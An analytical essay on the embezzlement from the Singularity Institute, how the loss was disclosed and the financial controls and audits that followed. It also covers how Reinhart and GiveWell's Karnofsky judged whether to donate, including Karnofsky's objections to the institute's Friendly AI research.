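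The outcome of the criminal case is less clear. One reader of *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, a repost of part of the critique, inferred from the stipulated judgments that the prosecution had failed, but such judgments normally come from civil cases, which can succeed or fail independently of a prosecution. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2018 on a no-contest plea to felony fraud charges, but did not explicitly connect it to this loss. A defendant who pleads no contest accepts conviction without admitting guilt.

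### Why the board reported it

Donors heard about the theft before the return was available. A commenter on *SIAI Fundraising* recalled that Vassar had sent an email about it in December 2009, but was unsure whether it went only to donors. Vassar wrote that someone had taken advantage of the institute's trust. He said pending legal action limited what he could say, and he invited further questions. The email's date suggests that Muehlhauser was mistaken when he wrote in May 2012 that the theft took place in 2010.

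A participant in the board's discussion said the members expected donors to react badly but decided to report the theft anyway, because they did not want secrets that others could expose and felt they owed donors honesty. The participant had also read that people who embezzle from charities typically move through several before one accepts the embarrassment of prosecuting them.

Muehlhauser feared that donors would punish the institute for its openness. He argued that thefts of this size are more common than they appear, because many charities keep quiet about them. He knew of one that had lost more and told nobody, expecting donors to punish it for the theft and give it no credit for reporting it. Another commenter compared this with companies that hide computer break-ins, and said that if most victims stay silent, the few that speak up look unusually careless.

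The argument is reasonable, but one anecdote cannot establish how often charities conceal thefts. A donor who compares the institute with a charity that has reported no theft may be comparing it with one that had a theft and hid it. But, as another reader objected, honesty about a failure does not excuse it. Muehlhauser agreed and said he had only been lamenting the likely reaction.

The institute also deserves more credit for emailing its supporters and pursuing the case in court, which it chose to do, than for disclosing the loss on its return. It had little choice about the return, because the full form included a question about such losses and this one was too large to leave out.

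Some readers still thought the institute had disclosed too little. One asked for the police report and the contractor's contract, and suspected that embarrassment was the real reason for withholding them. Karnofsky asked for less and accepted that the institute might have to omit some details, but he had seen no satisfactory official account of what had happened or where the case stood. In his July reply, Muehlhauser explained where the case stood but not how the theft had happened.

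### Controls, reviews and audits

The best available explanation, from the commenter who reported on the case in 2011, is that the contractor needed access to the institute's money to do the job and the institute did not supervise that access closely enough. Muehlhauser wrote more bluntly in May 2012 that there had been so "little monitoring of funds" that the institute did not notice the theft until the money was gone.

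The institute tightened its controls over several years:

| When | Change |
|---|---|
| February 2010 | The board begins meeting monthly |
| December 2010 | Staff begin compiling monthly financial reports |
| By about 2011 | Only the president and chief operating officer have full access to the accounts; others, including board members, can monitor them |
| By May 2012 | The institute has consolidated its bank accounts, and three or four people check them regularly |
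| By July 2012 | The checkers include a treasurer who is neither an employee nor a board member |
| Accounts for 2012 | First listed review by an independent accountant |
| Accounts for 2016 | First listed audit |

Most of these changes make it easier to notice a theft after it happens. One commenter proposed requiring two people to approve any large payment, perhaps over $5,000 or $10,000, which would help prevent theft. The new controls Muehlhauser described did not include such a rule.

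The institute's bookkeeping took longer to improve. Muehlhauser wrote that before September 2011 the institute had not followed best practices and had ignored its accountant's recommendations. In May 2012, more than two years after the theft, it was still looking for a good bookkeeper.

Several readers wanted an outside check. One consulted a friend studying accounting and finance, who said he would never give to an organisation without audited accounts. Muehlhauser replied that an outside accountant already prepared the institute's Form 990, but that its books were not yet in good enough order for an audit. He said the institute would need donations to pay for a bookkeeper and then an auditor, and offered to reserve gifts for this if donors asked. The institute therefore needed donors' money to produce the evidence that cautious donors wanted before giving. Another reader was unimpressed,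 saying that his girlfriend's family ran a smaller business and kept its books in order.

Yudkowsky replied that outside accounting was expensive and that the IRS standard was to begin audits when donations reached $2 million a year. California law, not the IRS, sets the $2 million threshold for requiring audits, but he was right that the institute was below it. He added that the institute had recently passed an IRS audit. That is some reassurance, but the IRS checks whether a charity has complied with tax law, which is different from auditing its accounts for donors.

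The institute began with a review, which is cheaper than an audit, and MIRI lists no audit before 2016. In a review, an accountant reports only whether anything suggests the accounts need correcting. An auditor seeks evidence from outside the organisation, such as a bank's confirmation of a balance, considers how someone might commit fraud, and gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair.

The difference matters for a theft like this one because someone who takes money and keeps the totals plausible could go undetected in a review, but would find it harder to explain to an auditor a balance that disagrees with the bank's. Even an audit can miss a theft, because auditors examine only a sample of transactions. Donors deciding whether to give in 2011 or 2012 had neither a review nor an audit report to consult.

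### Why Reinhart decided to give

Reinhart had never given to the institute when he began reading its returns, but he was already sympathetic to it. He worried about threats to human survival, and before writing *SIAI* he had pledged to pay for someone to attend one of the institute's rationality camps. He wanted to know whether he should give more. By the end he had decided that he should, but he had not yet settled on an amount his wife would accept.

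He had expected the institute to lose money and was surprised to find a surplus in every year except 2008. He read the growth in assets as a sign that it used its funds well without overspending. He thought it had also accomplished more in 2009 than in 2008 while spending less, with a larger Summit and a new programme for visiting researchers. He especially valued the Summit, because it could make unfamiliar ideas about AI respectable and attract people to work on them.

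The repeated surpluses Reinhart cited suggest that the institute lived within its means, but they are little evidence of whether it used its money well, since a surplus is money it has not spent. His comparison of 2008 with 2009 is better evidence, but it counts activities and cannot measure their value. He also mentioned the theft in only two sentences and drew no conclusion from it about the institute's management, although it had wiped out the 2009 surplus that he counted in the institute's favour.

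He was more cautious about what donors could learn from tax documents, which could not fully describe the institute's monthly activities or provide a way to measure its future success. He suggested asking staff what research was under way, whether they had a plan for particular problems and what they would do with more money. He also recommended seeking advice from GiveWell, and asked how donors would verify the value of the institute's core research. He thought many supporters would be deciding whether to continue giving and would need regular information to do so.

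Reinhart judged the institute by its finances up to 2009, which showed few signs of its weak management besides the theft. Muehlhauser started there as an intern in April 2011, the month Reinhart published his first draft. He later recalled, in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, that he had felt uncomfortable about suggesting that people donate, "because I could see it from the inside and it wasn't pretty". He was not the only person at the institute who felt that way.

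### Why Karnofsky would not recommend it

Karnofsky had doubts before the argument over the theft. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he wrote that his only knowledge of the issue came from two blogs and a conversation with Vassar, and he did not see the institute as a strong opportunity for donors. By May 2012 he had read much more of its work and spoken to many of its supporters. GiveWell as a whole supported the decision not to recommend the institute, but Karnofsky took sole responsibility for the arguments.

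His main objections concerned the institute's ideas about AI:

- **Friendly AI might be too hard to get right.** Suppose the institute built a vastly powerful AI and 100 of the world's best-qualified people checked the argument that its goals were safe. Karnofsky still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, because nobody would have tested the theory by experiment.
- **The institute neglected a safer kind of AI.** Karnofsky distinguished an "agent", which acts to achieve a goal, from a "tool", which works out possible actions and displays them for a person to consider. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which suggests a route but leaves the driver free to ignore it.
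- **The scenario was too specific.** Less general AI tools might change the world so much that earlier work on Friendly AI became useless. He thought it more than 90% likely that the institute's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

He concluded that the institute's work would most likely have no effect, and that if it did change the risk of human extinction, the risk would go up. A donor who accepted this would have no reason to give, even if the institute were perfectly managed.

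Karnofsky also thought the organisation itself had argued its case poorly, won few impressive endorsements and avoided ways of testing its own performance. He saw little evidence for its apparent belief that its staff and supporters were unusually rational. He added that it seemed to spend most of its time on things other than AI research, citing its strategic plan and published output.

The theft came last on this list. Karnofsky wrote that a loss so large relative to the budget should not occur in such a small organisation, and called it "a major failure of hiring and/or internal controls". This was his only argument based on the institute's finances. He did not object to its salaries, its reliance on large donors or the cost of the Summit.

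So the theft strengthened his case but was not essential to it. He said he was unlikely to view the institute favourably until it answered his objections about AI or changed its position. Recovering the money and hiring an auditor would not have answered those objections.

He advised people who wanted to reduce the risk of human extinction to put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor can recommend grants later. He thought withholding money would do more for the institute's mission than giving it, partly because it would encourage the institute to improve. He had a generally good impression of its new leaders and expected some progress.

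Some readers gave the theft more weight than he did. One commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique* could not imagine why anyone would invest in the institute, given "the missing money and the publication record". A reader elsewhere said that code is not much harder to steal than money, and that donors should demand strong security from anyone doing potentially dangerous AI research. The theft is only weak evidence about the institute's research security, because bank accounts and research need different precautions, but it is stronger evidence about whether the institute's managers noticed ordinary risks.

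### Was the problem money or management?

Muehlhauser read a draft of the criticism of the organisation before it appeared and conceded much of it. He told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered clearly in the institute's writing. Karnofsky counted this candour in the institute's favour.

In his July reply, Muehlhauser disputed the objections about AI, arguing that tools could also be dangerous and that making either kind of AI safe would require the same experts. He defended the spending on outreach as a necessary first step, because a team to work on Friendly AI would cost "at least a few million dollars a year" and need talented people who cared about the problem. By his estimate, the institute could not yet afford such a team in 2012, when it took in $1.6 million, its highest income up to then.

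He also thought reforming the institute would be easier than replacing it, since it already had supporters, staff and experience. He warned that the charity holding the money in the donor-advised fund would not be obliged to follow the donor's wishes.

People at the institute disagreed about why reform had taken so long. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a colleague told Muehlhauser that the recent improvements could not have happened without more funding than in earlier years. Muehlhauser replied that many of the changes had cost very little, including having a few people watch the accounts so that they would catch a theft sooner. Much of the rest was standard advice from *Nonprofits for Dummies*. When he became director and called the institute's advisers, most said that nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

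The colleague answered that the institute had needed money to hire Willey, Muehlhauser and others, and to try things until something worked. Another commenter, who had seen similar problems at Wikimedia organisations and a music association, said charities often take years to grow from groups of enthusiasts into professionally run organisations.

Muehlhauser's explanation that money "wasn't the barrier to doing many of those things" is more convincing where the theft is concerned. By 2009 the institute had a budget of more than half a million dollars and could have afforded to have a second person read its bank statements. The colleague did have a point about hiring, since Willey introduced the monthly financial reports and Muehlhauser introduced many of the later changes.
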